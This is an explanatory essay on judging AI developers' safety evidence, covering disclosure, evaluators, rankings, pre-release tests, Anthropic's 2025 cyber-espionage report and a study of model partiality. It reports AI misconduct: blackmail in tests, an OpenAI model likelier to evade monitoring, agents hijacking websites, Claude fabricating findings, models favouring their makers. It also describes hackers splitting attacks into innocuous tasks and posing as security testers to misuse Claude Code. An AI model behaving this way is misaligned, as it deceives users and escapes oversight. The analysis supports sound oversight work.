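The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on safety, found a large gap between its top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lower group disclosed much less about how it assessed risks. xAI and Meta are American, so the difference was not only between countries. Even Anthropic had left out a trial of how much its model could help people do harm, which the institute counted as a decline.

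Leading Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine models, the results were available by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

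The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A developer that releases one large model and nine smaller versions, but publishes tests of only the large one, would score 10%. The count also goes back to 2021, when AI was much less capable. There is no equivalent count for American companies, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The figure also doesn't measure how much testing takes place. The companies may have run tests privately, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety tests run by CAICT, a research body affiliated with the Chinese government. A customer choosing between two models still needs results for those models, and Chinese companies seldom provide them.

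### Does disclosure invite attack?

After Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, news coverage criticised Claude heavily. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought this unfairly punished Anthropic for publishing what others kept quiet. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present some of Claude's behaviour, such as reporting users to the authorities, as a desirable feature. A third pointed out that Anthropic had described such behaviour as a concerning extreme in its system card.

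OpenAI had a similar experience in September 2026. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to the company that it had admitted Astra would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring, and asked why it had released Astra. A company that had never tested for this, or had kept the result private, would not have faced that question.

But the same letter attacked OpenAI for staying silent. Outside researchers believed OpenAI had known by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. The senator's office asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites too, and why it had not disclosed those incidents.

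Silence therefore protects a company only while nobody else discovers the problem. Suppose Northgate would lose $10 million in sales by announcing a fault, but $50 million if someone else exposed it, because customers would also learn that Northgate had hidden it. Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance may be well above 20% for a model on sale, because outsiders can test it. It is probably much lower for a model that Northgate uses only internally, or for a pattern of harm that appears only in customers' private conversations.

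Exposure can also take a long time. *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts how General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but took ten years to recall about 2.5 million cars. The company paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

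This reasoning does not explain DeepSeek or Alibaba well. They release open-weight models, so they have little hope of hiding faults, yet they publish few safety results. They may expect exposure to do them little harm because many of their users care more about price, or they may be content to let others do the testing.

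## How should regulators use safety evidence supplied by competitors?

Regulators usually have to ask developers about dangers the developers haven't published, even though developers have the most to gain or lose from the rules. Developers' evidence makes up much of what is known about these dangers, so regulators shouldn't ignore it, but accepting it without scrutiny may let the company with the largest testing staff determine the rules.

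Courts and drug regulators have long relied on evidence from people who want a particular result. Some of their methods would work for AI, though none works perfectly even in its own field.

### Registering tests in advance

Under a registration rule, a company must tell a public registry what it will test and what would count as failure before it starts testing. It must later report the result, whatever it is, so that readers can see which results are missing.

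Selective publication can make evidence look stronger than it is, as it did with antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Doctors who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

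Registration seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, around when registration began, 17 found a benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, which left less room for new treatments to help.

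Registries need enforcement. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted none for 36%. The government could fine them more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. Goldacre led another team that compared the reports of 67 trials in leading journals with their registered plans. Fifty-eight of the reports left out planned measurements or added new ones without saying so.

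AI developers could evade a registry more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and hospitals. Northgate could test Calder's model in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register the test as if it had not yet run it. Calder's logs of Northgate's queries might expose this, but Calder would have no logs if the model were open-weight and Northgate ran it on its own machines.

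Researchers looking for unexpected failures also cannot register in advance what they will find. They could publish the discovery as exploratory, then register a repeat with new prompts on every company's models, including their own. Regulators should want this repeat before they rely on the blackmail rates in Anthropic's test, because the researchers had rewritten the scenario until Claude misbehaved. Compulsory reporting can discourage testing, as it did in Henry's model, so regulators would also have to require some tests.

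### Letting rivals answer each other

A regulator can send one developer's evidence to its competitors and give them time to reply. American agencies do something similar when they publish a proposed rule and invite comments. In the table-saw case, other toolmakers told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that SawStop had refused to license its technology to them, information SawStop had no reason to volunteer.

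This works only for the interests that take part. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments and that public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. If only Northgate and Calder reply, the regulator will hear little about harms both their models cause. It could pay an advocate to represent the public, as many American states do when electricity companies ask to raise their prices.

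The regulator could also require any developer that submits a finding about a competitor to run the same test on its own model and submit both sets of transcripts. If Northgate reported that Calder's agent leaked records in 8 of 100 attempts, it would also have to reveal that its own leaked them in 12. Some developers would prefer to submit nothing, so the regulator would need the power to order tests itself.

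### Requiring proof for comparative claims

American law lets a company sue a competitor that misdescribes either company's products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The suing company must prove that the claim is false or misleading. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company only has to show that they don't. The Federal Trade Commission separately requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

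Whether false-advertising law applies to a research paper depends largely on how a company uses it. ONY, which made a lung treatment for premature babies, sued over a journal article that linked its product to more deaths than a competitor's. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013, holding that a company cannot sue for false advertising over conclusions that scientists draw from honestly described data on a question still in dispute. In 2014 another appeals court upheld an order against PlastiPure, which had used a published study in sales material claiming that a competitor's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. A jury had found the claims false, and the court refused to excuse them just because scientists were still debating the subject.

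By this reasoning, Northgate would be advertising if its salespeople sent an insurer a chart of Calder's failures, but probably not if its researchers published the same chart in a journal. A system card or a post on the company's website is harder to classify, because it reports research where the company also sells its product. If Northgate sends the chart to a legislature, it is lobbying, which American law mostly protects even when the aim is to hurt a competitor.

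European rules require more of the company making the comparison. A 2006 directive allows comparative advertising only if it is not misleading and objectively compares relevant, representative and verifiable features. Courts can make the advertiser produce its evidence. In a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that advertisers must tell readers where to find the details needed to check a comparison. A developer that advertised a safety ranking in Europe might therefore have to show how it tested each model. But the directive covers only statements meant to promote sales, so it often would not cover a research paper either.

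Regulators cannot rely on advertising law alone, because it is slow and depends on someone being willing to sue. But they can borrow the European standard and refuse to consider any comparison that outsiders cannot check.

### Stating who would bear the cost

Regulators could require anyone who proposes a safety rule to state what they already spend on doing what it requires, how much more they would have to spend, and whether they own patents or sell services that others would need to comply. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 already makes federal agencies estimate how their rules will affect small businesses, but it does not apply to companies that ask for rules. Such a requirement for companies might have forced SawStop's owner to reveal its licensing terms at the start.

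Cost forecasts for rules are often wrong. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates and found that total cost had been overestimated for 14 and underestimated for only 3. Companies have reason to exaggerate the cost of rules they oppose and understate the cost of rules they support. Regulators should therefore give more weight to actual spending, such as what Northgate spent on audits last year, than to forecasts. They should also ask Calder about its own costs, because Northgate can only guess at them.

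### Independent evaluators

Regulators can also use testers that do not compete with the developer. Their independence depends on who pays them, who gives them access and who controls what they publish.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would examine its safety work from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can request redactions before publication, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

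Transluce otherwise controls its report, and it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers should therefore learn where information is missing, but not what it is. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. The ban on results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders can test only released models themselves.

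In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

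*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable if the delay is short and fixed in advance. Google's Project Zero also gives software makers time, but sets the deadline itself.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still face doubts about their independence. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Few people have the necessary skills, so a regulator that excluded everyone with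 such ties might struggle to find anyone. It could instead require evaluators to disclose their ties and wait before examining a former employer.

Charities have paid for much independent testing, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this money unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help start. A common fund would stop any one developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. But the developers could still keep the fund small or steer it away from harms that all their products share, so it would be safer for a government to collect and distribute the money.

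### Safety rankings

Some evaluators publish rankings, which regulators may find easier to use than long reports. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It also pays members of the public to attack models in competitions that hide each model's name.

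Gray Swan also sells testing to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers frontier developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. In the tracker, a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model may be harder to break. But outsiders cannot repeat a test whose questions are private, so a regulator should have another evaluator check a sample of the test before relying on its results.

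How a ranking counts failures also affects how far apart models look. In Gray Swan's November competition, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once against Terra and a 70% chance against Nemotron. A thousand attempts would have a 95% chance even against Terra.

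A ranking can also favour closed models over open-weight ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tracker. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters.

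Suppose Northgate's closed model and Calder's open one each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the same filter would catch 15 of the remaining 20. Northgate's service includes the filter, so its model scores 95, while Calder's scores 80. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could do, because anyone who downloads Calder's model can leave the filter off. But a bank choosing a model for its customers would add the filter to Calder's model, making it as safe as Northgate's. Artificial Analysis says it is simulating a motivated attacker, but it also wants the index to help people choose models. Publishing results both with and without filters would serve both purposes.

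The index combines refusals and useful answers into one score that gives refusals more weight, and the choice of weight can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and answers 98%. With equal weights, the second scores higher, 96.5 to 89.5. If refusals count nine times as much, the first scores higher, 97.1 to 95.3.

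Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among them. Several partners, including Nvidia and Nous Research, release open-weight models, so their interests do not explain why the method scores such models lower. But industry partners helped choose which harms to test. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy because the right response depends on judgement or context. This makes scoring easier, but a regulator who used only the index would miss those harms.

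### What governments can test or demand

Regulators would depend less on competitors' evidence if they could test models themselves. In the United States, such testing mostly requires the developer's agreement. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards, which lets CAISI measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

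In June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created another voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone grow a virus would not qualify. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers can do little to challenge that decision.

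The scheme could itself give some companies an advantage. Developers that join help the government choose which partners get early access to a model, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. A security company with early access could fix its software weeks before a competitor without it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

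The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export restrictions to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. The government can therefore block a model in practice, but it has published no standard for when to do so. In late September, six companies signed a White House accord that included independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it.

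Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the most capable models, including Mythos, but it too has relied on developers' cooperation. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse or delay access, and the institute could do little about it.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes that detailed rules for these evaluations took effect in August 2026, and that the draft let the Commission ask for a model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees.

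These powers let the Commission investigate, but they do not provide for routine testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to examine a model at the stage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Designing a rule for testing before release

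None of these governments runs a test that models must pass before release. Suppose a legislature wants one in a market with two developers of Northgate's size, each with revenue of $10 billion a year, and eight of Calder's size, each with $50 million. Each developer releases one model a year, and a full test costs $5 million. Both large developers' models and one small developer's model are dangerous enough to need the test. The table compares three versions of the rule.

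| Who takes the full test, and who pays | Dangerous models covered | Total cost | Cost to Northgate | Cost to Calder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at their own expense | 3 of 3 | $50 million | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (10%) |
| Developers with revenue above $500 million, at their own expense | 2 of 3 | $10 million | $5 million (0.05%) | Nothing |
| Models that fail a $100,000 screening test, paid for by a levy on all developers' revenue | 3 of 3 | $16 million | $7.8 million (0.08%) | $39,000 (0.08%) |

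The first version protects the public, but the share of revenue it costs Calder is 200 times the share it costs Northgate. The second spares Calder but misses a dangerous model. The third covers every dangerous model and costs all ten developers the same share of revenue. If Northgate supports the first version and opposes the third, it probably cares about more than safety.

The third version depends on the screening test. If that test misses one dangerous model in five, the rule would cover an average of 2.4 of the three dangerous models. The legislature could raise this to 2.8 by sending the large developers' models straight to the full test. It could also pay for the tests from general taxation instead of a levy. The FDA charges drug companies more than $4 million to review a full application and waives the first fee for small companies. Critics of that system worry that an agency becomes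 too friendly to the companies that fund it, so if the legislature uses a levy, it should set the amount itself instead of letting the agency negotiate it with the developers.

A developer that chooses the test questions can regain the advantage that a levy removes. Suppose Northgate's model fails 2% of the questions Northgate wrote and 10% of those Calder wrote, while Calder's model does the reverse. A test using only Northgate's questions would make Calder's model look five times as dangerous, but an equal mix would give both a failure rate of 6%. The agency should therefore accept questions from every developer and choose among them without telling anyone which it will use. Outside researchers would need to write the remaining questions, especially on harms that no developer wants to raise.

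The law should set a result and let developers choose how to reach it, as the table-saw proposal did with its artificial-finger test. No open-weight model could comply with a rule that required developers to monitor accounts, however safe the model was. If the law instead limited how often an attacker could succeed, Calder might pass by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, though it would still find some tests harder because attackers can retrain its model.

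A delay can cost a small developer more than a test. Calder earns about $4 million a month. If it has no other model to sell, waiting 90 days would cost it about $12 million in revenue, more than twice the price of the full test. Northgate could keep selling its previous model while it waited. A 30-day limit on the wait would reduce Calder's loss to about $4 million. The agency would need enough staff to meet the deadline and a way to extend it when a test finds something serious.

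A test at release would not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators with the same access as employees. A better rule would also require a test before a developer gives a powerful internal model access to important computer systems. This change would improve safety. It would also make the rule less useful to the largest developers as a competitive weapon, because they have the most powerful internal models and would bear most of the extra cost.

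## How can a reader judge a developer's safety claim?

Regulators can order tests and demand records, but most readers of a safety claim can do neither. They see a published result and usually know that the company behind it benefits if they believe it.

### Why profit matters but does not refute a claim

A safety claim can be true even if its developer profits from it. But the profit influences which results readers see, and therefore how much a published result should persuade them.

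Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Calder's model is more dangerous than Northgate's. If it is, Northgate publishes an adverse report 90% of the time. If it is not, Northgate still publishes one 10% of the time when it uses a single test fixed in advance, because a test can be wrong. If Northgate can choose among several tests, that rate rises to 30%, which is roughly what three such tests would produce.

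The table shows that Calder's model would be worse in 300 of 1,000 cases like this one.

| How Northgate decides what to publish | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Chance that a report is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fixes one test in advance | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| It chooses among several tests | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| It publishes 90% of the time, whatever the truth | 270 | 630 | 30% |

Even when Northgate can choose among tests, its report should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 56%. A reader who ignores the report because Northgate profits from it is assuming that Northgate would have published it whether or not the claim was true. Some companies might, but that assumption needs evidence too. If the reader forgets that Northgate could choose its test, the estimate rises too far, to 79%.

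A repeat of the test by someone with no stake in the result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a university runs one new test, fixed in advance and with the same error rates. The 56% rises to 92% if the new test also finds Calder's model worse, and falls to about 13% if it does not.

Real readers will not know these percentages, but they can still ask how likely the company would be to publish the claim if it were false.

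### Questions to ask

- Does the result hurt the company that published it? Companies rarely invent bad news about themselves. Suppose a company publishes only half of the true bad results about its own model, and a false one 1% of the time. A reader who starts at 30% should then be about 96% sure of any bad result it does publish.
- Did the company report every test it ran? A company that runs ten tests can nearly always find three on which it beats an equally safe competitor.
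- Can outsiders repeat the result? If they can, a false claim is risky to make, and readers do not have to rely on the company's word.
- Did the company test its own model in the same way? If not, a buyer cannot tell whether switching would help. Even when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models by agreement, some of the methods favoured one side.
- What remedy does the company propose? A finding can be true and still not justify the rule or restriction that the company wants. If the remedy would burden competitors that do not cause the harm, it needs separate evidence.
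- Who sells the remedy? A company that sells protection gains from making the danger look large and from making cheaper protection look inadequate.

### The cyberattack report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored it.

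The hackers built software that split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. They also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and breaking in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

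Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security specialists wanted more proof. A report on a hacking campaign normally includes indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers and digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations use these technical traces to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Anthropic published no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US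 cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had speeded up or how often people had to step in.

Other companies had published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had released technical traces with its own report on hackers who appeared to use AI.

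Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This did not help members of the public decide whether to believe the report, though some caution may have been reasonable. SC Media explained that victims may need to finish their own investigations before speaking, and that governments coordinate carefully before publicly blaming anyone.

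The incident was awkward for Anthropic because hackers had tricked its product into attacking governments. But it also advertised the product's capabilities, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers saw it as marketing. Publishing it is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's honesty than publishing a purely damaging result would have been. Anthropic also chose this case from all the misuse it knew about. It called the attack unprecedented but gave no figures for how other hackers were using Claude.

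Nobody outside Anthropic could check the figure of 80% to 90%, because the company did not show how it calculated it from the number and speed of Claude's requests. The full report applied the figure to tactical work, but the shorter summary on Anthropic's website applied it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, so the narrower claim is more accurate. The summary also claimed at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

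Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, and its report contained no evidence about any other model. It still wrote that the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models, which made the incident look less like a weakness of Claude in particular. OpenAI had reported in October that hackers were using its models, but the examples The Stack quoted were much simpler, such as prototypes of basic malware.

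Anthropic recommended that security teams try using AI for defence, that developers keep investing in safeguards, and that companies share more information about threats. It did not ask for a new law. Anthropic sells AI that security teams can use, and it described Claude's abilities as "crucial for cyber defense".

### LeCun's charge

Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation after reading about the AI cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

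The complaint about dubious studies had some support, since specialists had found large gaps in the evidence. But those gaps do not show that Anthropic invented the attack or misjudged its importance. The claim about open models fits the report poorly. The hackers had used a closed model and got around its safeguards, which does little to promote closed models, and Anthropic's recommendations did not mention open ones. Anthropic also did not argue in the report that nobody can ban hackers who run a model on their own machines, as a campaigner against open models could have done.

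LeCun had interests of his own. Meta, where he worked until the end of 2025, had released some of the best-known open-weight models. He then founded AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion and which TechCentral.ie describes as open source. His company is betting on a different technology from the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so he may gain if investors lose faith in those models. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs … face a big bubble explosion* says that his criticism of the two companies is not "entirely selfless".

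Having a stake does not make LeCun's charge or Anthropic's report false, but it is a reason for readers to check both by looking for evidence that would exist only if they were true. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes LeCun as saying that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Draft bills, letters and meetings with legislators could support that charge. The public record so far supports a weaker one, because Amodei opposed a ban on open models in July 2026 but asked for compulsory tests that some of them might fail.

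### What happened in 2026

Anthropic later supplied some of the missing context in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most used it to prepare, for example by writing malware. The attack in the November report was therefore far from typical. The hackers behind it used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, no more than some much less dangerous users. They stood out because their software let Claude carry out one step after another with little help.

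These figures still come from Anthropic, which chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail. They cannot show how common such attacks are among hackers who use other models.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it had investigated had adopted the November hackers' approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) answers some of the earlier criticism. It names the malware used by one group of Russian-speaking spies, has a section for indicators of compromise, and cites a July Microsoft report on how the same group stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. It also warns that its cases are not typical misuse. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another section, in which Anthropic had a competitive interest, that accuses seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Microsoft's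 evidence about the spies does not confirm those accusations.

Government agencies that sell no models provide a better check. In September they had not yet seen the change. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen one in early November.

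Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency may have learned about some attacks only some time after they happened. Organisations in several industries had reported incidents involving software that directs AI agents through an attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

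One victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a free hacking tool of this kind, and disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The EU had never before reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

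These attacks make Anthropic's main claim much more believable than it seemed to sceptics in 2025. Hackers can now have AI agents do much of the work of an intrusion, and they no longer need to build the software themselves. But the later attacks are separate from the campaign Anthropic described, so they cannot confirm the figure of 80% to 90% or that China was behind that campaign.

The NCSC's findings also support Beaumont's point about familiar techniques. It found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that basic security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now. AI mainly makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is still a serious change for an organisation that has left an old password in use for years without being breached. Its best remedy is to fix such weaknesses, whether or not it also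 buys Claude.

The evidence on open models is mixed. The NCSC blamed the fall in attackers' costs partly on cheap, capable open models, which supports some of the worry about them. But it also blamed people who illegally resell access to AI models, so restricting open models would leave attackers with another source.

The danger may soon grow. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that this warning came after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. A reader in November 2025 had none of this evidence and could reasonably believe that the attack had happened, doubt the exact figures, and wait for confirmation from someone else.

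### Asking a chatbot to judge

A reader short of time might paste a company's report into a chatbot and ask whether to believe it, but that company or one of its competitors may have made the chatbot.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. They put the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. They asked, for example, whether a story was accurate and whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Another model then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its wording, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods before running the tests.

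A company with only minor scandals will get gentle answers from every model. To allow for this, the researchers measured how much more gently each company's models treated stories about that company than other stories, then subtracted the same difference for other companies' models. Suppose Northgate's models average 3.4 on stories about Northgate and 3.0 on other stories, while other companies' models average 3.1 and 3.0. The difference is 0.4 points for Northgate's models and 0.1 for the others. The 0.1 is due to the milder stories, which leaves 0.3 points of partiality.

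The study reports partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. The table also converts it into points on the five-point grading scale.

| Maker of the models | Partiality | Approximate points out of five |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

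The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no clear evidence of partiality at Alibaba, Meta or Google. Most of the effects are too small for a user to notice in a single conversation, but they could still influence public opinion if millions of people ask similar questions.

The researchers showed a DeepSeek model a story in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model's answer, one of the most lenient, was no, partly because the accusation came from a direct competitor. That rivalry was a real reason to treat the claim with caution, but the answer used it as a reason to dismiss the claim.

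Anthropic's models were more likely to express doubt about bad news concerning Anthropic than about bad news concerning other companies. A keyword search flagged 22% of their answers about Anthropic, and 9% of their answers about other companies, for wording that suggested the story might be fake. Two Claude models, and no others in the study, also sometimes included a reminder that Anthropic had made them and that their answers deserved some scepticism.

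For each of the four companies with partial models, the newest model was the least partial. The problem may be shrinking, but OpenAI's newest model scored only 0.001 below an older one. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since, so the figures may not describe the chatbots people use now.

The study does not show why the bias exists. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might create the bias by accident, for instance by training them on documents its employees wrote.

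Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company, or none, on politically sensitive subjects. Asking narrow questions may also help, since the models that graded the answers followed a detailed scoring guide and did not favour their own makers, even though the company in each story was not hidden from them. For example, instead of asking a chatbot whether a company is trustworthy, a reader could ask whether its report states how many tests it ran, then find the passage and check it.
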